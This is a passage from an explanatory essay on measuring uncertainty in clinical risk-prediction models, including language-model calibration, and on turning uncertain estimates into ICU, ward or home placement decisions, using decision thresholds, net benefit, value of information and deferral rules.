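In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) built two models of the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. One used 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 died, and the other used a random 500 of the same patients, of whom 35 died. They then refitted each model 10,000 times to measure how much its estimates varied. The model built on 500 patients gave one person a 24 percent risk of death, with an interval from about 8 to 58 percent. The intervals from the large model were far narrower, but a doctor who saw only "24 percent" could not tell which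 model it came from.

For simpler models, a formula can replace the refitting. The CRASH calculator for head injuries uses logistic regression, so statisticians can calculate an interval from the uncertainty in its weights. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59 percent risk of death or severe disability at six months, with a 95 percent interval from 47.7 to 69.3 percent. Riley and colleagues note that every value in the interval still means a high risk. IMPACT, another well-known head-injury calculator, shows no interval.

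A bootstrap interval reflects only the patients in the original records and one way of building the model. If those records came from younger patients abroad, every new sample does too. To give a new patient an interval, the hospital also needs the refitted models or equivalent information, but most developers supply only the final formula.

Bayesian models produce an interval differently. The developer begins with a range of plausible values for each weight, called a prior, and uses the training data to narrow it. The result is a distribution of possible weights. Drawing weights from it many times and calculating the woman's chance each time gives a range of estimates for her. This works well if the form of the model and the prior are reasonable, but the distribution doesn't account for doubt about either, or about whether her hospital resembles the one in the data. Riley and colleagues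 describe a Bayesian model of cancer patients' need for urgent care after chemotherapy in which the estimates were less certain for Black patients than for others, a difference that an average over all patients would have hidden.

### Asking many models

An ensemble is a group of models that make predictions for the same patient, and the amount they disagree is used as a measure of uncertainty. In *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records* (Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues, 2020), researchers at Google trained 200 neural networks to predict death in hospital among intensive care patients. The networks differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Their AUCs were nearly identical, at about 0.86, and they were well calibrated overall, but for some patients the highest and lowest estimates differed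 by as much as 57.5 percentage points.

Disagreement between the networks also grew with patients' age, so an estimate for a woman of 82 is probably less certain than one for a younger patient. Dusenberry and colleagues found that a single Bayesian network could reproduce much of the disagreement with far less computation than 200 separate networks.

Agreement within an ensemble is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because all its members learn from the same records. Two hundred networks trained on the pneumonia data from the 1990s would probably all have learned, wrongly, that asthma protects patients.

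Ensembles may not improve calibration much either. *CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models trained on hospital notes, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 is perfect). For death within 30 days, a single model scored 0.064 and an ensemble 0.060. The paper's own method, which trains the model to be less confident where it tends to err and pulls each estimate toward the death rate among similar patients, scored 0.038. Deaths counted extra in the training data for all the models, which tends to raise estimates, so part of the gain may come from correcting this. All the patients also came from one hospital database, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform elsewhere.

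### How many patients like her

Effective sample size expresses an interval as a number of people. If doctors had n past patients with exactly the woman's measurements, they could simply count the survivors, and the variance of that proportion would be p(1 − p)/n. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, set this equal to the variance of the model's estimate, which they obtain by refitting the model, and solve for n:

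n = p(1 − p) / (variance of the estimate)

Turning the formula round gives an approximate 95 percent interval:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the woman's 37 percent estimate is based on an effective sample of 20 similar patients, the standard error is √(0.233/20) = 0.108, and the interval runs from about 16 to 58 percent. With 2,000 patients, a hundred times as many, the interval is only ten times narrower, running from about 35 to 39 percent.

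Thomassen and colleagues used the same dataset of heart-attack patients as Riley and colleagues. They trained five types of model on data from 23,034 Americans, and all five had an AUC of 0.82 or 0.83 when tested on patients from other countries. The last column below shows the interval around an estimate of 37 percent if it were based on the median number of patients.

| Type of model | Median effective sample size | Lowest for any patient | Interval around 37% |
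|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 35–39% |
| Elastic net (regression that shrinks weak inputs) | 1,930 | 59 | 35–39% |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees built in sequence) | 353 | 3 | 32–42% |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 30–44% |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 | Too few patients to calculate |

In a dataset of 23,034 people, the estimate for a typical patient could be based on thousands of others or on only four others. The random forest used standard settings, so tuning it might make it do less badly.

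The table does not prove that logistic regression is the best choice. Logistic regression applies one smooth formula to everybody, so each patient adds information about all the others. Its effective sample size for some low-risk patients was over 60,000, more than the number of people in the data. If the formula has the wrong shape, much of that apparent evidence is not real. Thomassen and colleagues therefore define the measure on the assumption that the model is correct, and leave out differences between developers' choices.

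Effective sample size is easier to explain to a family than a variance. Thomassen and colleagues suggest telling patients how many people of similar age and illness the estimate is effectively based on. They expect that a patient might then ask whether any of those people were women. Patient groups consulted by Riley and colleagues generally wanted to hear about the uncertainty in their own estimates. Riley and colleagues still advise against telling every patient by default, because the information confuses or distresses some people.

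### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction can be used with almost any model to report a set of outcomes that will include the actual one at a chosen rate, such as at least 90 percent of the time. The developer sets aside some patients whose outcomes are known and scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome. The developer then finds the cutoff below which about 90 percent of the scores fall. For a new patient, the system reports every outcome whose score would be below the cutoff. The guarantee holds if the new patients come from the same population as those set aside.

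This method is of limited use when the outcome is yes or no. The system reports "survives", "dies", both or, occasionally, neither. "Both" is always correct, but it doesn't indicate whether the patient will survive. The method also doesn't give a range around an estimate such as 37 percent.

The guarantee also holds on average across patients, not for the woman in particular. Suppose the cutoff is 0.6. For her, "survives" scores 1 − 0.37 = 0.63, which is above the cutoff, while "dies" scores 0.37. The system would report only "dies", with a nominal confidence of 90 percent, although 37 in 100 patients like her survive. The overall guarantee can still hold because the system is right more often about easier patients.

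In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, the first day's notes on intensive care patients with kidney failure. They asked it 30 times per patient whether the patient was at risk of dying in hospital. The conformal sets included the right outcome for 90.4 percent of patients, just above the target, but the figure was 99.7 percent for patients who died and 81.1 percent for those who lived. The sets contained both outcomes for 67.1 percent of patients, and some confident predictions were wrong.

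The test group contained equal numbers of deaths and survivors because the researchers had discarded most of the survivors. Only 19.3 percent of the original patients died. If coverage stayed at 99.7 percent for patients who died and 81.1 percent for survivors, coverage among the original patients would be 0.193 × 99.7 + 0.807 × 81.1, or about 85 percent. The guarantee would fail because the mix of patients had changed. Setting a separate cutoff for each outcome would fix this problem, but researchers would have fewer patients from whom to set each one.

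### Checking the estimate against new patients

A calibration curve starts from what happened to patients, whereas all the methods so far start from the model. The hospital applies the model to patients whose data was not used to build it, and plots their observed survival rate against the estimate. The interval around the curve at 37 percent shows the plausible range of actual survival rates among patients with that estimate.

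This check can expose wrong models as well as imprecise ones. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a model gave a group of breast cancer patients a 20 percent risk of recurrence within five years. In new patients, the interval for the actual risk was about 25 to 45 percent, which excludes the model's estimate.

The curve's weakness is that it groups patients by their estimate alone. With enough patients, even Model A from the earlier example, which could not distinguish strong patients from frail ones, would have a very narrow interval around 37 percent. Separate curves for patients over 80, or for frail patients, would help reveal this failure, but each would have a wider interval because it would include fewer patients.

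### Can language models state their own confidence?

A language model can produce a percentage estimate from the nurse's notes. Developers can also use the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes". Neither number is an observed frequency, and in most tests from 2025 and 2026 they were badly calibrated for hospital outcomes.

In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how likely emergency patients were to go to intensive care within 24 hours. Both models' estimates were far from the observed frequencies, while a conventional model trained on the hospital's own data was almost perfectly calibrated. GPT-3.5 had a good Brier score of 0.06, but its AUC of 0.52 was barely better than chance. When an event is rare, a model can get a good Brier score by giving nearly everyone a low risk.

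The problem has persisted in newer models. *MedJev* (2026) reports that a medical model of the same name, with no training on the specific task, estimated the risk of death in hospital at 31.2 percent on average, when only 2.6 percent of patients died. Researchers often summarize such gaps as the expected calibration error. They group patients by predicted probability, measure the gap between predicted and observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps. The model's error was 28.6 percentage points for death in hospital and 14.7 points for admission from the emergency department.

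A model's prediction can depend as much on the wording of the question as on the patient. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, used an open model, Qwen3-8B, to predict which cancer patients would die within 90 days of leaving hospital. It predicted death for 69 percent of them with one wording and 36 percent with another. When the researchers added five earlier patients with their outcomes as examples, the figure fell to 18 percent, close to the 16 percent who died. The model's answers followed the number of deaths among the examples. Accuracy rose to about 83 percent, still slightly below what predicting survival for everyone would have achieved, and the model ranked patients less well than with the better wording alone. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* also found large differences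 between prompts in intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain.

*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* is a partial exception. In it, a language model estimated the risk of a complication of brain bleeding. Its probabilities showed "limited but acceptable agreement" with outcomes, though they tended to be too high.

Besides overestimating death, language models tend to be overconfident, which is a slightly different fault. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study across many kinds of task, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were underconfident on the easiest tasks and most overconfident on hard ones, and predicting whether a very sick woman of 82 will live is hard.

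Training on real outcomes can correct much of this. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes a language model whose calibration error fell from 18.0 to 3.8 percentage points after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In *MedJev*, recalibration, an adjustment fitted to patients with known outcomes, cut the error from 28.6 points to 0.7 for death and from 14.7 to 4.1 for admission, but an adjustment fitted on one test did not reliably improve the estimates on another. Many of these studies used small or older models, so they do not show how well the strongest current ones would do. Their results still indicate that a hospital should not treat a language model's percentage as a survival rate until it has checked that model's estimates, made with the exact prompt it will use, against its own patients' outcomes.

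### A narrow interval around the wrong number

Conventional models have the same problem when they are moved between hospitals. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports on two recalibrated models that predict death in intensive care. The main model had a calibration slope between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 is ideal, on three further groups from the database used to build it. On an outside database the slope was 0.72, which means its predictions were too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

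The comparison model, built from decision trees, had a better slope on outside data (0.84) but overestimated deaths overall. Its average error was 0.40 on the log-odds scale, which is the scale of the total z in the logistic formula. A shift of that size would raise the woman's total from −0.53 to −0.13, and her chance of survival from 37 to about 47 percent. If the original estimate had rested on an effective 2,000 patients, its interval would have been 35 to 39 percent. That interval would correctly describe how much the estimate varies between samples of the original patients, but its upper end would be 8 points below the rate at her hospital.

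The error could also be in the opposite direction, as it was for Beil and colleagues' patients aged 80 or over. So a doctor at a hospital using a model developed elsewhere cannot tell from the interval whether 37 percent is likely to be too high or too low.

An interval that allows for differences between hospitals requires data from several of them. Barreñada and colleagues recommend leaving out one hospital at a time, training the model on the others and testing it on the one left out. The spread of the errors across hospitals suggests how far off the model might be at a new one. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log-odds scale, less than the shift in the last example. The woman's interval would widen from 35–39 percent to about 24–52 percent, and adding patients from the same hospitals would hardly narrow it. The wider interval still assumes that her hospital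 differs from those in the study no more than they differ from one another.

A hospital can instead test the model on its own patients. It would have to follow about 90 patients with estimates near 37 percent for six months to learn their actual survival rate to within 10 percentage points, and about 360 to learn it to within 5.

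## Turning the estimate into a placement

The woman's doctors must choose a bed for her tonight using the estimate they have, because they cannot first follow 90 similar patients for six months. They need a rule that turns a probability into a choice, and they need to know whether doubt about the probability should change that choice.

### The decision threshold

Decision theory assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is for the patient. The expected utility of a choice is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A decision threshold is the probability at which two choices have the same expected utility.

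Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, credit Pauker and Kassirer with the first derivation of such a threshold for medicine, in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the argument. Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p. Treatment improves her outcome by B if she has the disease and worsens it by H if she does not. On average, treating her gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when

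p = H / (B + H)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10 percent, and doctors should treat anyone whose chance of having the disease is higher than that.

This formula is for an uncertain diagnosis, but the main doubt about the woman is whether she will survive. For such cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a different threshold, which is the harm of treatment divided by the relative reduction in risk. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives an example that fits this threshold, in which a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1 percent of patients. The drug is worth taking only if the risk of a heart attack is above 10 percent, because a tenth of 10 percent is 1 percent. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would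 be 5 percent.

To apply this to the woman, her doctors must measure the burden of intensive care in the same unit as its benefit. The burden includes the risk of delirium and weakness, and days on a machine with little time with her daughter. Suppose she would accept this burden only if it raised her chance of being alive in six months by more than 5 percentage points. The burden is then 5 points. Her risk of death is 75 percent on the ward and 63 percent in the ICU, a relative reduction of 16 percent, so the threshold is 0.05 / 0.16, or about 31 percent. Her 75 percent risk on the ward is far above that, which favors the ICU.

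The calculation works only if intensive care lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion. In the earlier example of three patients with the same estimate, the first had a 65 percent risk of death on the ward, also far above 31 percent, but the ICU would have lowered it by only 2 points, which is less than the burden. A hospital that has separate estimates for the ICU and the ward should therefore compare the benefit directly with the burden and admit the patient if the benefit is larger.

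### Net benefit

A threshold settles what to do for one patient. To judge whether using a model would help patients as a group, researchers calculate its net benefit, which subtracts the harm of unnecessary treatment from the good of necessary treatment. For N patients and a threshold t, it is

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

True positives are patients above the threshold who have the disease, and false positives are those who don't. The last factor is the exchange rate between the two. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, illustrate it with 100 men who might need a biopsy for prostate cancer, 25 of whom have an aggressive cancer. A new blood marker is high in 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25. A doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one aggressive cancer has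 a threshold of 10 percent, so each unnecessary biopsy offsets one-ninth of the benefit of finding one.

| Threshold | Net benefit of biopsy for all | Net benefit of biopsy if the marker is high |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.1% | 19.4% |
| 10% | 16.7% | 16.4% |
| 20% | 6.3% | 9.5% |

At a threshold of 10 percent, using the marker spares 25 men an unnecessary biopsy but misses three cancers, a slightly unfavorable trade. It is worthwhile only for doctors and patients whose threshold is above about 11 percent. The AUC could not have shown this because it ignores how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

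The same calculation applies to intensive care. Suppose a hospital sees equal numbers of the three kinds of patient in the earlier example, whose benefits from the ICU are 2, 12 and 30 points, and each admission carries a burden of 5 points. Admitting everyone is equivalent to 9.7 additional survivors per 100 patients, while admitting only the second and third kinds is equivalent to 10.7. A model that gives all three kinds the same estimate of 37 percent cannot achieve the better result because it doesn't distinguish between them.

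### Why 37 percent does not choose a place

Vickers and colleagues point out in their 2019 guide that nobody can act on a risk of 40 percent without knowing whether that is high or low for the decision at hand. In decisions about intensive care, a high risk of death can be a reason for more treatment or for less. In the guide's example of surgery to relieve symptoms of advanced cancer, doctors would want to avoid operating on the patients most likely to die within three months.

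The three invented patients in the table below all have a 37 percent chance of survival in the ICU. Each entry is the chance of survival minus the burden, both in percentage points. Burdens are relative to being at home, so a burden of 7 in the ICU and 2 on the ward makes the ICU 5 points more burdensome than the ward, as before.

| Patient | ICU | Ward | Home | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
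| The woman | 37 − 7 = 30 | 25 − 2 = 23 | 5 − 0 = 5 | ICU |
| Same wishes, smaller gain from the ICU | 37 − 7 = 30 | 35 − 2 = 33 | 5 − 0 = 5 | Ward |
| Same chances as the woman, but wants comfort at home | 37 − 35 = 2 | 25 − 22 = 3 | 5 − 0 = 5 | Home |

The second patient differs from the woman in her chance of survival on the ward, while the third differs only in what she wants. She would give up most of her chance of survival to avoid a hospital stay, so the option with the lowest survival is best for her. The 5 percent figure for survival at home is only a guess.

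### A forced choice under uncertainty

So far we have treated the 12-point benefit as known, though the evidence for it is weak. Suppose her doctors think the ICU would add either 2 points or 22, with equal probability. After subtracting the burden of 5, they find that she would lose 3 points in one case and gain 17 in the other. The average is a gain of 7, the same as if the benefit were certain to be 12.

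This is true of any spread around the same average, because expected utility is linear in the probability of survival, so each additional percentage point adds the same amount. *Progression to the mean* (Sadatsafavi and Riley, 2026) shows this for net benefit. Treating a patient whose risk is p contributes (p − t) / (1 − t), where t is the treatment threshold. This is linear in p, so if p is uncertain, only its average matters, and the doctor should treat when that average is above t.

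Vickers and colleagues conclude that someone who has to choose should generally take the option with the highest expected utility, even if the difference is not statistically significant. They compare this to choosing between two bus routes home that take 30 and 35 minutes on average. A person in a hurry should take the 30-minute route even if the data cannot rule out that it is really the slower one, because they cannot wait for proof and tossing a coin would be a worse way to choose.

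The alternative is to admit patients only when the estimated benefit is statistically significant. Grieve and colleagues' estimate for older, very sick ward patients favored the ICU, but its interval included a large harm. A hospital with this rule would therefore leave all of them on the ward. Nobody has proved that the ward is better for them either, so the rule only favors whichever place the hospital treats as the default.

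Riley and colleagues are more reluctant to act on a very uncertain estimate. They say that doctors could not use their small heart-attack model for some patients because its intervals are wide. Setting the model aside is sensible if the doctor has something better to go on. But she still has to place the patient, and her own impression also implies a probability, usually one without an interval. She can combine the two probabilities, giving the model's less weight when its interval is wide, and apply the same decision rule to the resulting average.

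Barreñada and colleagues show how often the choice of treatment depends on the model. They used a 10 percent risk of ovarian cancer as the threshold for surgery. Even among models trained on 10,000 patients, there were on average 11 percent whose recommendation for a given woman differed from the majority's. They still defend using such models, and accept that two equally useful ones may recommend opposite treatments for the same person.

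### When uncertainty moves the average

Most models calculate a patient's risk from a single set of weights. A more careful method calculates it for every plausible set of weights and takes the average. The two results can differ, which may change the decision for a patient near the threshold.

Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5 percent. The fitted model put his risk at 5.1 percent, so he should have had the biopsy. When they refitted the model many times, his average risk was 4.7 percent and the median was 4.3 percent, and the expected utility of a biopsy was slightly lower than that of no biopsy. The decision changed because the better estimate was below his threshold. His preferences were the same, and the uncertainty interval was not used to override the estimate.

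The average can be higher or lower than the original model's estimate. In logistic regression, the curve that converts the total z into a probability shifts the average toward 50 percent if the uncertainty about z is symmetric. In the man's case, the refitted models mostly gave lower risks than the original, and this outweighed the shift toward 50 percent.

The effect is modest for the woman. Suppose the total behind her 37 percent has a standard deviation of 1, which gives an interval from 8 to 81 percent. Her average chance of survival in the ICU would rise only to about 39 percent. If her 25 percent on the ward were equally uncertain, it would rise to about 28 percent. The benefit of the ICU would shrink from 12 points to about 11, still well above the burden.

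Across many patients, averaging does help when there are few training data. Sadatsafavi and Riley tested it on the heart-attack data that Riley and colleagues had used, with a threshold of 2 percent. They measured how much the models improved on the better of two policies, treating everyone or treating no one. With 500 training patients, averaging raised this gain by about a fifth, from 0.0253 to 0.0303 on a standardized scale. With 250 training patients and one common fitting method, averaging helped as much as having 77 more patients. With 1,000 patients, it helped only a little. Like a bootstrap interval, the average doesn't account for differences between hospitals.

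### What more information would be worth

Uncertainty also matters when the doctors can learn more before they choose. The value of information is the expected gain from doing so. Its upper limit is the expected value of perfect information, the gain from learning the truth:

value of perfect information = average result if the doctors learn the truth first − result of the best choice now

In the earlier case, the ICU adds either 2 points or 22. If the doctors choose now, they admit her, for an average net gain of 7 points. If they knew which figure was right, they would keep her on the ward if it was 2, gaining nothing, and admit her if it was 22, for a net gain of 17. The average gain would then be 8.5 points, so the knowledge is worth 1.5 points.

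A normal distribution is more realistic than two equally likely values. With an average net gain of 7 points and a standard deviation of s, perfect information is worth

s × φ(7/s) − 7 × Φ(−7/s)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point. The last row below uses a standard deviation that matches the width of Grieve and colleagues' interval for older, very sick ward patients.

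| Standard deviation of the ICU's benefit | 95% interval for the benefit | Chance that the ward is better | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 6 to 18 | 1% | 0.01 points |
| 10 points | −8 to 32 | 24% | 1.4 points |
| 14 points | −15 to 39 | 31% | 2.8 points |

In every row, the doctors should admit her if they must choose now. In the first row, further investigation is almost worthless because it would hardly ever change the decision. In the second, it would lead the doctors to send her to the ward about one time in four, and she would be about 6 points better off each time they did.

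How close the estimate is to the threshold matters as much as how wide its interval is. If the burden were 12 points instead of 5, the two places would be equally good on average. Perfect information would then be worth 4 points with a standard deviation of 10. With a standard deviation of 3, it would be worth 1.2 points, over a hundred times as much as in the table.

Perfect information here means knowing the true benefit for patients with her measurements, not knowing whether she will live. Real tests and delays provide less information. With a standard deviation of 10, a test that removed half of the variance would be worth about 0.6 points, so it would not justify a delay that lowered her chance of survival by 1 point. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer turned this reasoning into a rule for diagnostic tests with two thresholds. The doctor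 should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only between them.

Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, applied the idea to whole models. They used data from 1,000 patients to model the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack, and assumed that doctors would treat more aggressively when the risk exceeded 2 percent. At that threshold, treating one patient who would otherwise go untreated and die is worth 49 unnecessary treatments. They then refitted the model on 1,000 resampled datasets, took each refitted model as the truth, and measured how much worse the original model performed.

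| Strategy | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.0478 |
| Use the model | 0.0484 |
| Use the true risks | 0.0489 |

Perfect information was worth 0.0005, or one more true positive for every 2,000 patients with no increase in unnecessary treatment. The model had improved on treating everyone by only 0.0006, so knowing the true risks would have brought 87 percent more improvement than the model did. When the researchers used all 40,830 patients, the value of perfect information fell below 0.00001.

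The second result still leaves room to learn more when the dataset is large, because Sadatsafavi and colleagues count only the uncertainty that comes from a limited sample. They leave out unmeasured inputs and differences between the original patients and new ones, which may account for most of the uncertainty in the woman's case.

### Choices that can be undone

When doctors expect to learn more soon, a choice they can reverse is worth more than its immediate expected utility suggests. Suppose the burden of a full ICU stay is 15 points for some patient, and her average benefit is 12. If the doctors had to commit to a full stay, they should keep her on the ward. But suppose also that the benefit is either 28 points or −4, with equal probability, and that one day in the ICU, with a burden of 3 points, would show which. If she stays only when the benefit is high, the plan is worth

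0.5 × (28 − 15) + 0.5 × (0 − 3) = 5 points

Admission is now the better choice, although a full stay is on average a mistake. The calculation assumes that moving her back after a day restores the chance she would have had on the ward. It also assumes that the doctors will know more the next morning. If they won't, the option to stop is worth nothing. A time-limited trial of intensive care is based on this reasoning.

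Starting on the ward is reversible too, as long as someone notices in time that she is getting worse. A patient who stops breathing at night may not reach the ICU alive. So whether the ward or the ICU keeps more options open depends on how closely the ward staff watch her and how fast a team can come. This doesn't contradict Vickers and colleagues, because the doctors still maximize expected utility, but they compare whole plans, including later decisions, rather than single placements.

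Sadatsafavi and colleagues make a similar point about hospitals. Under standard theory, whether to adopt a model and whether to study it further are separate questions, but they become linked when adoption has unrecoverable costs, such as rewriting guidelines and building the model into the records system. A hospital may then reasonably wait for better evidence even if the model looks beneficial on average.

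### Aversion to ambiguity

All of these calculations use a weighted average. If the doctors know only that the ICU's benefit is somewhere between −8 and 32 points, they can't calculate one until they decide how likely each value is. Economists call this ambiguity. It is common in medicine, since a model from another country may be wrong by an amount that nobody has measured. Many people prefer known risks to unknown ones, and some decision theorists consider this reasonable.

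*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) compares rules for such cases. One rule is to find the lowest expected result that the evidence allows for each choice, then take the choice for which it is highest. This protects against unsupported optimism. Another, minimax regret, is to take the choice whose largest possible loss, compared with the best alternative, is smallest. Dominitz and Manski show that when doctors know only an interval for a probability and must give similar patients the same treatment, minimax regret amounts to comparing the middle of the interval with the threshold.

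Suppose the woman's chance of survival on the ward is known to be 25 percent. Her chance in the ICU is either 17 or 57 percent, and nobody can say which is more likely. Subtracting 5 points for the burden of intensive care leaves the ICU worth either 12 or 52 points, compared with 25 for the ward.

| Rule | Choice | Value of learning the truth first |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, highest average | ICU | 6.5 points |
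| Best worst case | Ward | 0 points |
| Smallest possible regret | ICU | 13 points |

The rules disagree about both the placement and the value of information, as Iskandar finds in general. A doctor who considers only the worst case would place zero value on learning whether the ICU could more than double the woman's chance of survival, because in the worst case the answer would leave her on the ward anyway.

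The worst-case rule has another weakness. Suppose instead that the patient's chance of survival is known to be 37 percent in the ICU, but is either 5 or 45 percent on the ward. The benefit of the ICU is still either 32 or −8 percentage points. But the worst case is now 5 percent survival on the ward and 37 percent in the ICU, so the rule now favors the ICU. A cautious doctor would thus make opposite choices about the same possible benefit, depending on which place researchers had studied more. Whichever the doctor chooses, the chance of survival in one of the two places remains uncertain.

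The rule could also be unfair to the very old and to members of minority groups, whose estimates are often the least certain. If a hospital gave less weight to an uncertain benefit from intensive care, it would refuse these patients more often simply because researchers had collected less data about them.

These replies do not supply the missing weights. Equal weights are a convention too, and a doctor who uses them should check whether other weights would change the decision. In the first version of the example, the ICU is better on average if the 57 percent figure has at least about a one-in-three chance of being right. If everyone involved thinks it more likely than that, they can agree on the ICU without agreeing on a probability. If some put it at one in five, their disagreement affects the decision, and more data would help settle it more than a different decision rule would.

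Sadatsafavi and colleagues note that patients and doctors are risk-averse on average. Risk aversion has no effect when the only outcomes are living and dying, because expected utility is then a straight-line function of the probability of survival, but it matters when outcomes vary in degree. A woman who dreads surviving with severe disability can give that outcome a very low utility, and her expected utility will then reflect her dread without any special rule for uncertainty.

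The same is true of an example from Riley and colleagues, in which a model gives two men a 0.5 percent risk of prostate cancer, with an interval from 0.1 to 10 percent. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might decide against a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might worry about the 10 percent and ask for more information. The younger man has more to gain from early treatment, so his threshold is lower and further information is more likely to change his decision. The two men can therefore respond differently without either being averse to ambiguity.

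### Who sets the utilities

Much has depended on the burden of 5 points, which no dataset contains. For research, Vickers and colleagues (2016) suggest that a doctor choose a range of reasonable thresholds. In their example, a urologist chooses 5 to 20 percent for a biopsy. Below 5 percent, a man's risk would be no higher than a typical 70-year-old's, and close to the 4 percent risk of infection from the biopsy. Above 20 percent, hardly any patient would refuse the biopsy. Vickers and colleagues think patients should generally take part in decisions about their own care, but need not help set this range, because it already allows for differences between patients.

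A range is enough to judge a model, but the woman needs one decision. Djulbegovic and colleagues include in their formula a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with the outcome it prevents. If the woman minded those harms twice as much as her doctors assumed, the burden would be 10 points and she should still go to the ICU, but at three times as much it would be 15 and she should stay on the ward. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* proposes finding such preferences by asking people which mistake they would regret more. Asking a breathless patient is difficult, so doctors may have to infer her answer from what she and her daughter say about her life. A hospital with few free beds may also want to count the loss to the next patient, but it should keep that loss separate from the woman's own burden so that nobody mistakes a shortage of beds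 for her preference.

Mistakes about utilities matter only when they change whether the burden exceeds the benefit. For the woman, any burden below 12 points favors the ICU, so a doctor who assumes 5 when the true burden is 9 does no harm. If the true burden is 15, admitting her leaves her 3 points worse off. Dominitz and Manski find that when a model's probabilities are correct, the largest possible loss from a wrong threshold equals the distance between the threshold used and the right one.

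Even the right threshold can lead to bad decisions if the model is wrong. Model C in the earlier example estimated a 30 percent chance of survival for strong patients whose true chance was 60 percent. If a treatment were worthwhile only for patients with at least a 50 percent chance, doctors who used Model C would wrongly withhold it from all the strong patients. Lowering the threshold to 25 percent would correct this error. Dominitz and Manski therefore recommend choosing the model and the threshold together. This works only if someone knows how the model is wrong. A hospital that knows this can usually recalibrate the estimates instead, so that the threshold remains the lowest chance of survival at which treatment is worthwhile.

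Choosing how to define the outcome is a judgment about utility. If the woman cares only about surviving with no loss of independence, the proportions from the French trial reduce her 12-point benefit to about 5 points, assuming that ICU and ward survivors recover equally well. Her 5-point burden, if she rates it on the same scale, would then cancel the benefit. Her clinical measurements and the model's output would not change, so a system designed only to maximize survival would still send her to the ICU.

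## Waiting, testing and handing the case to a clinician

Before choosing between the ICU, the ward and home, the woman's doctors can repeat a measurement, order a test, start a treatment that they can stop later, or ask a more experienced colleague. A system has the same options, and it can also hand the case to a clinician, which researchers call deferral. Each of these options takes time, during which her breathing is getting worse.

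### When waiting is worth it

The doctors should wait for an answer when

(chance that it changes their choice) × (gain when it does) > (loss per hour) × (hours of delay)

The left side is a simple form of the value of information. Suppose that each hour without a placement lowers the woman's chance of survival by half a percentage point. This figure and those below are invented, and they leave out the discomfort and expense of the tests.

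| Option | Delay | Chance of changing the choice | Gain if it does | Expected gain | Cost of delay | Wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the oxygen reading | 5 minutes | 5% | 6 points | 0.3 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Blood test | 1 hour | 20% | 4 points | 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Lung scan | 3 hours | 25% | 5 points | 1.25 | 1.5 | No |
| Examination by an ICU specialist | 30 minutes | 30% | 5 points | 1.5 | 0.25 | Yes |

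The scan would give the doctors more information than the blood test, but it takes too long to wait for. They can still order it, place the patient in the ICU and move her to the ward later if the result supports that. The specialist's examination is the best option if the specialist can come within half an hour. If she is busy for four hours, waiting for her loses 2 points and the doctors should go ahead without her.

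As in the earlier example of one day in the ICU, doctors should start a treatment that they can later stop if the expected gain to patients who would continue is larger than the burden on those who would stop. But a failed attempt at ventilation through a mask can leave a patient worse off than if she had never started. *Performance of noninvasive ventilation in acute respiratory failure in critically ill patients* cites studies in which patients died more often if they needed a breathing tube after the mask failed than if they had the tube from the start, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. A short attempt may end before the mask has had time to work, a long one may delay the tube, and researchers have not settled how long to try. If the woman gets a mask tonight and would accept a tube, her doctors should agree beforehand when they will check her and which signs would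 mean that the mask has failed.

### Rules for deferral

The simplest rule is to defer every case above a set level of uncertainty. A common measure is entropy, which for a probability p is

u = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)]

The entropy of a survival estimate, measured in bits, is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when the chance of survival is 50 percent. At 37 percent it is 0.95. A system that refers cases to a clinician when entropy exceeds 0.5 would refer every patient whose chance of survival is between 11 and 89 percent.

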